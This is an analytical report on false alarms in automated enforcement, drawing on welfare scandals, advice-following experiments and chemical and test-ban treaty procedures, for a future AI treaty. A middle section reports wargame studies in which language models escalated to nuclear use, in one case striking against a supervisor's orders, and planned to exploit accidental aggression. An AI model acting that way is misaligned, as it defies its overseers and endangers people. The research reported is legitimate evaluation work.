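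Both automated systems reversed the burden of proof. Robodebt recipients had to disprove a debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Requiring the accused to supply evidence is easier to defend when nobody else can get it, but the Australian department had the legal power to obtain it from employers and stopped using that power to save money.

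The RoboDebt scheme counted recipients' failure to respond against them. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces part of the commission's report, says that only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, and it left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Others logged on and confirmed their annual income because it was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. A treaty verifier would need to know that a government had received a request and was able to answer it before presuming a violation from its failure to cooperate.

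Collection often started before anyone had reviewed the case. If a recipient had not arranged repayment within 28 days of the debt notice, the department automatically withheld part of their benefit. It also sent most of its orders to banks and the tax office automatically. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department stop collecting while someone disputes a debt. That would not protect people who did not know they had a debt. In Michigan, a state audit found that poor notices had prevented people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

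Staff had little power to intervene. MiDAS was designed to run without them. In Australia, a whistle-blower said officers could not check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. The department publicly dismissed these claims but introduced a manual check, which the commission took as a sign that some of the claims were right. Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so a false debt counted as a success. A treaty monitor that had to justify its budget by finding violations would have a similar incentive.

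Appeals helped individuals but did not change the rule. By the end of May 2017, an Australian tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases, roughly one for every 15,000 people with a debt. The government neither followed these rulings nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question, and the software kept averaging everyone else's income. The commission recommended that officials publish important rulings and report them to senior staff, and that agencies let independent experts examine the rules their software applies. Under a treaty, an appeal body would also need the power to suspend a faulty rule for every party, because cancelling one penalty would leave the rule in place.

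### When the accused is a state

A treaty monitor could easily repeat the averaging mistake. Suppose a data centre trains one declared model in March, and the monitor has only its total electricity use for January to March. If the monitor spread that total evenly over the three months, the data centre would appear to have been training in secret in January and February.

Most governments would be much better at contesting an erroneous penalty than someone who had just lost a job. They have lawyers and engineers, they would receive the notice, and their intelligence services might discover what had gone wrong. A treaty body would also be more careful about accusing a country that could retaliate. But a small state with a few rented data centres might be nearly as helpless as a benefit recipient, and so might a company whose government did not think its case was worth a dispute.

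The small number of parties also makes it practical for people to review every case. Robodebt sent out 20,000 letters a week at its peak. The earlier example of 1,000 data centres produced about 52 false alarms a year, or one a week, which a small team could investigate. Saving staff time was the main reason to automate welfare enforcement. That reason would hardly apply to a treaty, so the argument for automatic penalties would have to be based on speed.

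A faulty rule would be harder to spot in a treaty monitor than in a domestic system. The fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme became obvious because thousands of people told similar stories within a few weeks. If a treaty monitor wrongly accused three countries in a year, each case might look like a separate political dispute, and there would be too few cases to estimate an error rate.

Governments may also find it harder than benefit recipients to prove their innocence, despite their greater resources. A recipient can show payslips from an employer with no reason to lie, but a government accused of secret training would offer records from data centres it might control, and its rival could suspect forgery.

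A wrongful penalty is more dangerous when the penalized party can retaliate. People with false Robodebts could not penalize the Australian government in return, but a government whose chips were disabled might disable its accuser's chips, which could start the cycle of retaliation that game theory predicts. Australia's courts could also enforce a settlement against their own government, whereas international appeal bodies usually depend on the losing state to comply. Even a state that complied might be unable to repair the damage. Australia could return the money it had taken, but if an AI developer lost its lead over a rival because of a wrongful shutdown, compensation five years later would not restore that lead.

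## Experiments: how people and AI systems judge alarms

When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings in which staff had played some part, it reversed nearly half of them. Its records do not show whether those staff trusted the computer too much, had too little time or would have made the same mistakes without it. Experiments can separate these causes because the researchers know which warnings are false and decide at random who receives them. However, the subjects are rarely officials, and their answers have no real consequences.

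### Machine advice about an aircraft

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias, and unjustified rejection of it algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged whether ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

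People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so if half the advice was right, it differed from people's answers about half the time. Assuming that few people changed their answer when the advice matched it, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice differed.

When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Knowledge and skill were not randomly assigned, so other differences between these people could explain the results. The experiment did randomize how the AI was described, and calling it extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

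Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where people could spot bad advice by looking carefully at the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The paper's headline figures of 9.0% and 3.9% are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

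The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the civilians. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets had volunteered for the survey and took it three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is probably too high. The civilians received AI advice in 45% of rounds, or about 1,580 of their 3,510 easier rounds, and the paper's count covers 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a person's correct first answer and the person kept it, which is not a rejection of advice.

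In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, the monitor raised about 52 false alarms a year and two true ones. Reviewers who upheld false alarms as often as the civilians did would pass on about nine a year. Reviewers who upheld them at the cadets' rate would pass on about four, still twice the number of true alarms. The cadets also had a picture they could check. A reviewer who sees only the power trace that triggered the false alarm might do much worse.

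### When people stop responding

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a real warning, as staff at the THORP reprocessing plant did after they had learned to tolerate alarms. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system more after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. Their own experiment had only ten rounds, too few to measure how such distrust builds up.

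Suppose reviewers investigated alarms only as often as past alarms had proved true, which is 3.5% of the time in the example. They would follow up about one in 30 real violations, even though the monitor had detected 95% of them.

Making the monitor more accurate would reduce wrongful findings, but by less than its designers might expect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed more bad advice from automation whose accuracy was constant than from automation whose accuracy varied. For example, if a better monitor raised a tenth as many false alarms but its reviewers upheld them twice as often, wrongful findings would fall to a fifth of their previous number rather than a tenth.

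Military crews using real weapons have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn blame these partly on errors in the automatic tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly on crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Neither always trusting the machine nor always doubting it would have prevented both the Patriot accidents and the shooting down of the airliner.

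### Language models in simulated crises

A treaty body might also ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to interpret an alarm or recommend a response. Researchers have mostly tested these models in imaginary nuclear crises, where a wrong recommendation would do the most harm.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. They tested five models this way, with ten runs in each of three scenarios. All five escalated early, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those of a version of GPT-4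 without safety training. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested eight models on 76 crises written for the study. The models had to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up 8% of answers from the least aggressive model, ERNIE, and 23% from the most aggressive, GLM.

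The team put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officials asking the same question could have received very different advice. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

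The models also advised countries differently, choosing a nuclear option an average of 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of the difference may be appropriate given the countries' different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

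The models could not ask for more information, which is usually the best response to a doubtful alarm. In a follow-up test, the researchers let them reject all the options. On questions about arms control agreements, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed to cooperate under certain conditions. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look more rigid than it would be as an adviser.

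Other designs produced far more nuclear strikes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game in which launching guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

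A small change in the instructions could matter as much as the language. In a version where its side was already winning, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs when prompted in English. When Touchent also told it to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the 93% rate is too far above the other two to be chance.

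In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 games. Each turn, they chose from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 played cautiously in open-ended games and aggressively in games with a fixed last turn. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to this difference. All three of these recent studies tested GPT-5.2, so their designs can be compared.

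| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Win a long crisis game | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Win before a fixed last turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs |

A long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the rules of the exercise matter at least as much as the model. The models in both games were told to win and had no real population to protect. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own wargame, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of the escalation is still unknown. Matlin (2026) concludes in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot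 establish that it is safe to use in a real crisis. That seems right, so a treaty body could reasonably reject a model for failing such a test but should not adopt one because it passed.

### Accidents that look like attacks

One feature of Payne's games resembles a false alarm. The software occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was an accident, and the opposing model could not distinguish it from a deliberate move. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Some of the models that had suffered an accident then planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness it had given them.

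In the games, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident worsened an already extreme choice. Models like these could make a conflict between two automated enforcers harder to end.

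In one game, repeated empty threats also misled Gemini 3 Flash. Its opponent, GPT-5.2, had often threatened more than it did. Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 attacked that turn and won. The episode shows that a written warning about a risk may not affect the decision that follows, but one game between two programs does not show how people respond to repeated alarms.

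The same was true of doubts models expressed about themselves. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. A treaty body should therefore not count a model's stated doubts as a safeguard. A rule that sent every doubtful case to a person would be safer, but only if the model's confidence was accurate. The 11 models Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on average.

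### AI systems as judges of evidence

Judging an accusation is a different task from choosing a response to it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) comes closer to testing judgment, because it tested models on a real conflict in the Middle East as it unfolded, giving them only the information available at the time. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many parties. If this pattern holds for treaties, a model might be useful for checking whether chip deliveries match an inventory, but less useful for deciding whether a government meant to deceive.

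A model might also treat the same evidence differently depending on which country is accused. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a model could save 1,000 of its own side's civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test is too small and informal to support much on its own, but a monitoring body could easily run a similar one by swapping the country names in its own case files and checking whether the verdicts change.

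A panel of models is less useful the more mistakes its members share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average error correlation of 0.77 between the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but removing the suspect questions left the correlation at 0.78.

A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n equally accurate judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is:

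n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges (3/2.54), while three human forecasters with a typical correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Kim and colleagues found that models shared even more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design, so three versions of one company's model would be an especially poor panel. They add that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, which may explain part of the overlap between accurate models.

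None of these studies measures how often a model would accuse an innocent party when violations are rare. Measuring this takes many innocent cases. Suppose a model judged 151 of them, the number of scenarios in Jensen and colleagues' full benchmark, and made no mistakes. Its false-alarm rate could still be 2%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. In the example with 52,000 tests a year, a 2% rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent cases without an error.

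A treaty body would need to repeat the test for each new model. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) announced the nuclear benchmark in December with results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Fitoussi had tested Sonnet 5.5 the month before. A treaty body could avoid this problem by keeping one tested model in service, but it would then be using an older model.

### Subjects and real warning crews

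Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983, behaved more like the cadets than the civilians. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the computer reported an attack with its highest level of confidence, but Petrov put the chance that it was real at 50%. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that he doubted the alarm partly because the system was new and relatively untested. The cadets also trusted an adviser less when told it was still in testing.

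Petrov's decision to dismiss an alarm he thought had a 50% chance of being real makes sense if he thought wrongly confirming an attack would be much worse than wrongly dismissing one. In the aircraft experiments, the survey attached no consequences to either mistake, so it measured whether people believed the advice, not whether they would have acted on it. People facing real consequences might be more careful than the subjects, or they might freeze or panic, as the *Vincennes* case suggests.

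The American officers of June 1980 could also check other sensors and telephone another command post, while the survey's subjects had to decide alone within seconds. An experiment on individuals cannot reproduce what went wrong that night, when procedures continued after the officers doubted the numbers. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams in the laboratory to find out whether an organisation's standing procedures can make its staff rely on a machine more than they would by themselves.

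## Treaty texts: screening out frivolous or mistaken accusations

Standing procedures kept the American alert of June 1980 going after officers had stopped believing the alarm. Procedures can also stop a doubtful accusation, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty include detailed ones for that purpose. Under both treaties, only a government can request an inspection of a suspected violator, so a monitor's alarm doesn't lead to an inspection unless a government decides to act on it.

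### The chemical convention: from a question to an inspection

A government with doubts about another can start by asking for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the other government must reply within 10 days and explain how its reply resolves the doubt. The question can also go through the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which may take up to a day to forward the question and another day to forward the reply. If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, it can ask again, and the council can have experts examine the evidence. If the doubt isn't resolved within 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of all the member states.

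Ten days would probably be enough for the operator of a wrongly suspected data centre to produce its job records, but it might also let a guilty operator finish a training run.

The accuser can instead go straight to a challenge inspection, although China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must exhaust all consultations first, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The European Union replied that negotiators had deliberately weakened the wording on clarifying the matter from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". The EU has the better argument, because the same sentence of the treaty preserves the right to request an inspection. The accused may therefore have no chance to explain before inspectors set out.

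FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a copy of the detailed rules kept by the Federation of American Scientists, lists what a request must contain:

- the state to inspect and the point of entry
- the size and type of the site
- the suspected violation, the provisions it would breach and the information behind the suspicion
- the name of the accuser's observer

The rules set no standard of proof for that information. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete and, if necessary, helps the accuser complete it, but does not judge whether the evidence is convincing.

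The council must meet within 12 hours of receiving the request, according to the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997). In that time, three quarters of all its members can stop the inspection if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the council's discussions may not delay it.

A sincere mistake is neither frivolous nor abusive, so a request based on one would pass this screen. If a faulty sensor convinced a government that its neighbour was making nerve gas, the inspectors would have to discover the error on site. The screen also depends on requests being rare. If all 52 yearly false alarms in the earlier example became challenge requests, the council would have to meet about once a week at 12 hours' notice.

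### What inspectors may see

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then dispute the accuser's boundary around the site and propose a larger one. It has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the site and another 72 to negotiate, so it can keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours. Meanwhile, the team can log and check vehicles leaving the site, to make it harder to remove evidence.

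Access is then "managed", meaning that the two sides negotiate what inspectors see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the convention, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

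An honest government with military secrets can therefore clear itself without revealing them, which makes a mistaken accusation less harmful. A data centre would need different rules. Guards at the gate can stop a lorry full of drums, but the host could send a trained model out over a cable, or delete it, well within 108 hours. If the host could log off its computers, inspectors might not see the only evidence they came for.

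One of the convention's methods would work better. Instead of opening a whole site, the host may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings, or of places inside one, and search only those. If 5% of the racks in a data centre were running a hidden job and inspectors chose 20 racks at random, they would have a 64% chance of picking at least one that was running it. They would still need a way to recognise the job, and it would have to be still running when they arrived.

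### The test ban: approval within 96 hours

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (text from the Centre for International Law, 1996) gives a government 48 hours to answer a request for clarification, instead of 10 days. As before, the accuser can skip this step and ask for an inspection, but the accused then gets a chance to respond before the council decides.

The accuser must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring network, on its own technical intelligence, or on both. Some governments objected to allowing national intelligence because only a few countries have much of it, but the United States insisted. The request must also give the approximate place and time of the suspected explosion, the boundaries of the area to search and all the data behind the suspicion.

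Within six hours, the Director-General must pass the request to the accused state, which then has 72 hours to explain. The treaty's Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If the Director-General and the accused state both used all the time allowed, the council would have 18 hours left to consider the explanation.

FAS's *Article IV*, a copy of an American analysis of these rules, describes this schedule as a compromise. Some negotiators wanted the council to wait for a formal report on the accused government's explanation, while others feared that short-lived traces of an explosion would disappear during the delay. The schedule also gives an innocent government a reason to answer quickly, since the council may approve the inspection without its reply.

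Negotiators argued longer over the vote. Some wanted a "red light" system, as in the chemical convention, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the council stopped it. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which the council had to approve each inspection before it could start. They settled on a green light requiring 30 of the council's 51 votes, though some governments had wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34.

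Once inspectors are at work, they must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council (26 members) votes to end it. The inspectors need the same majority in favour to drill for radioactive samples or to extend the inspection beyond 60 days, up to a maximum of 130. The highest voting threshold therefore applies at the start, when the council has the least evidence for judging a doubtful accusation.

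### Two defaults and two kinds of error

Neither the accuser nor the accused votes on whether a chemical inspection should go ahead. The test-ban treaty has a similar rule, although the American analysis explains it mainly as a way for governments outside the council to be heard. The table assumes that the accuser and the accused are both on the council and that neither votes.

| | Chemical convention | Test-ban treaty |
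|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
| Members able to vote | 39 | 49 |
| If the council does nothing | Inspection | No inspection |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Largest vote that still fails | 30 of 39 (77%) | 29 of 49 (59%) |
| Members who can decide the outcome by not voting for a change | 9 | 20 |

In the chemical council, stopping an inspection takes three quarters of all members, so an inspection would go ahead even if 30 governments called the accusation abusive. Because the rule counts all members, even the accused helps its accuser by not voting. Greengarden says eleven members are needed to protect a request, which is right if that number includes the accuser and the accused. The test-ban council could fail to approve an inspection even if 29 governments found the accusation sound. Twenty allies of the accused could block the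 inspection by abstaining, whatever the evidence.

The chemical rule therefore allows more needless inspections and the test-ban rule more missed violations. The difference makes some sense because a test-ban inspection can last 130 days, about 37 times as long as a chemical one. In the invented units used earlier, an inquiry was a loss of 1 and a missed violation a loss of 50, so an inquiry was worthwhile if the probability of a violation was above 2%. If the loss from an inspection rose in proportion to its length, the threshold for a 130-day inspection would be 43%.

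But the test-ban council can end an inspection after about four weeks, including three days to consider the progress report. Committing only to those four weeks would be worthwhile at a probability above about 14%. That favours a lower threshold for starting an inspection than for continuing it, the opposite of what the negotiators chose. They were also worried that governments would use inspections to spy, a risk that does not depend much on how long an inspection lasts.

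These calculations treat the council's vote as an estimate of the probability of a violation. Governments may vote to support an ally or a trading partner, so a 59% vote in favour doesn't mean a 59% chance of a violation. Neither voting rule would work in an agreement between only the United States and China, because excluding the accuser and the accused would leave nobody to vote.

### Penalties for abusive requests

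After a chemical inspection, the council reviews the report and considers whether anyone broke the convention, whether the request for inspection was within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to make that request. If the accuser did abuse that right, the council considers whether it should pay some of the inspection's cost.

The test-ban treaty has stronger penalties. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider whether to act against the accusing state. It can charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to serve on the council. The treaty is not in force, so nobody has applied these penalties.

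None of the listed penalties compensates the accused, and they apply only to abuse, not to honest mistakes. This limit is sensible, since penalizing every mistake would discourage governments from reporting real doubts. But with an automated monitor, a government that wanted to harass a rival could press for a very low alarm threshold, then pass on each alarm in apparent good faith. An AI agreement could partly address this problem by recording who set the threshold and how often the resulting alarms were false.

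### The safeguards route: four decisions before a sanction

The IAEA's process has more steps between suspicion and penalty. Under its Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members vetoes them.

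The Board adopted its 2005 finding against Iran by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, and reported the case to the Security Council five months later. Iran had several chances to change course in the 15 months between the finding and the sanctions, and an innocent state would have had time to find new evidence.

The IAEA Board of Governors has considerable discretion in deciding whether to find a state non-compliant. In 2004, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. That was a reasonable response to a small experiment that South Korea had disclosed, but it also shows that an ally of powerful states may get more patience than a rival.

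Abstentions matter less on the Board than in the test-ban council, because the Board needs only a majority of those voting for or against. In June 2025, it again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. A rule as strict as the test ban's would have required 21 votes, and the resolution would have failed.

Four separate decisions protect against error less than they might seem to, because the later bodies rely heavily on the inspectors' report. Those bodies can judge whether the violation is serious and decide what to do about it, but they are less able to notice that a laboratory contaminated a sample. The veto is no better as a protection against mistakes, because it protects the permanent members and their allies whether or not they are guilty.

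### Confidential commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union had no higher body to judge them, so they created the Standing Consultative Commission, where each could question the other in private. It began work in the early 1970s, after the two countries had agreed to limit missile launchers and missile defences. Later treaties set up similar commissions, which could clarify a disputed activity or agree on new procedures, but could not make a finding against either side without its consent.

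Private consultations were useful for resolving false alarms. In 1973, American intelligence detected new silos at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet Union explained that they were underground control posts, and the United States accepted this after discussions and further intelligence. Because the exchange was private, the Soviet Union could explain a military site without publicising it, and the United States was not embarrassed by dropping the accusation.

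A guilty party could exploit the same privacy. In 1983, the United States detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location and direction broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The commission could not settle the matter, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

Secrecy also keeps out independent experts like those who helped correct the Kara Sea accusation. An AI commission could reduce this problem by letting a few outside experts examine the evidence under a duty of confidentiality. The commission would be a good place to discuss the first anomaly, but a company whose chips had already stopped would need another remedy as well.

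### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) reports that no government had requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. Nor had any requested the convention's formal procedure for investigating the use of chemical weapons. The 12-hour vote had therefore never screened out a request.

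The rules might still have discouraged weak accusations, since a government that expected to lose the argument would not want a council to review its evidence. But this cannot explain why governments with strong suspicions did not use the procedure either. In 2000, the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, but did not ask for an inspection.

The lack of requests doesn't mean that everyone complied. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. In May 2026, inspectors working with its new government found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The organisation's staff could not have ordered a challenge inspection. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), its head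 expressed concern about growing allegations of chemical attacks but said that only member states can start an investigation.

A better explanation is that accusers fear an inspection would miss a real violation. A guilty government might move its weapons before inspectors arrived, then present the clean result as proof of innocence. Suppose the chance of a violation is 50% and an inspection would find a real one half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls only to 33%, but the accused government will announce that the inspection cleared it. The accuser may also have to reveal secret intelligence to support its request. Greengarden cites a suggestion that this was why the United States did not pursue its accusation against Iran.

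The political consequences probably matter more. A challenge inspection is a public accusation, which may offend an innocent government and lead it to demand an inspection in return. Governments have been willing to use less confrontational procedures, even though these could also have found nothing. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its fact-finding team in Syria, for example, could establish whether an attack had taken place but had no mandate to say who was responsible.

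Greengarden quotes the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker's warning that the longer governments leave the procedure unused, the more politically charged a request to use it becomes. An AI agreement could avoid this by making short-notice visits routine. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without any accusation. If inspectors regularly visited data centres chosen at random, a visit after a false alarm would attract little attention.

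### Rules under pressure

Setting a deadline in a treaty does not guarantee that anyone will meet it. By May 2025, 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, although the convention requires it. Twenty had given either no visa information or information that did not apply to the inspectors. Staff can practise packing and travelling quickly, but exercises do not test whether a state would let them in, because the host has already agreed to.

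Security problems can cause longer delays. The OPCW (2026) reported that inspectors reached one Syrian military base in January 2026, after postponing the visit in 2025 because nobody could guarantee their safety. They had asked the authorities to protect undeclared items there, some of which might count as chemical weapons. An automatic rule might have treated the delay as a refusal to cooperate, even though both sides had agreed to it.

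Funding is another weakness. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions (Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Its head warned that it was in a "precarious situation", and it might have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria.

Unpaid contributions can affect which accusations lead to an inspection, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Under both treaties, a member that owes at least two years' contributions normally loses its vote, but the number of votes required stays the same. Each lost vote therefore makes it harder for the chemical council to stop an inspection and harder for the test-ban council to approve one.

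Governments can also bypass the procedures. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, firing 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre alone. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice the year before and found no sign of a violation. Those visits were weak evidence of innocence, because Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for the first one and the inspectors did not see every area. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. An inspection might have found nothing at Barzah, but it would have tested the accusation before the missiles destroyed the site.

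Member states eventually penalized Syria by suspending its voting rights in 2021, after investigators had linked its air force to chemical attacks, and restored those rights in July 2026, as reported in Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). They made both decisions without a challenge inspection.

Procedures that have worked for years can stop. New START's inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Its commission last met in October 2021, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In the treaty's last years, each side still had doubts about the other but no longer had inspectors or a working commission to resolve them.

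## Legal practice: standards of proof, automatic sanctions and appeals

Treaty procedures can determine whether inspectors investigate an accusation. Other parts of international law cover what happens next, including how much proof a body needs before it acts and what remedies a wrongly punished party has.

### How much proof, and for what

In January 2026, the OPCW (2026) reported that its investigators had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder in an October 2016 chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people they could name. International fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information but not certainty. Even so, the team spent about 21 months on the case, reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and checked whether someone could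 have staged the scene.

The standard allows the team to name those responsible in a report, but only the OPCW's member states can make a final finding of non-compliance. The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed Syrian forces for attacks in 2017. The Executive Council discussed the report that July, as The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes, and gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

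The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, requires stronger proof for the gravest charges. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), Bosnia's case against Serbia, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but that the evidence did not show that Serbia was responsible for their acts. On the lesser charge of failing to prevent the genocide, the court required "a high level of certainty" and ruled against Serbia.

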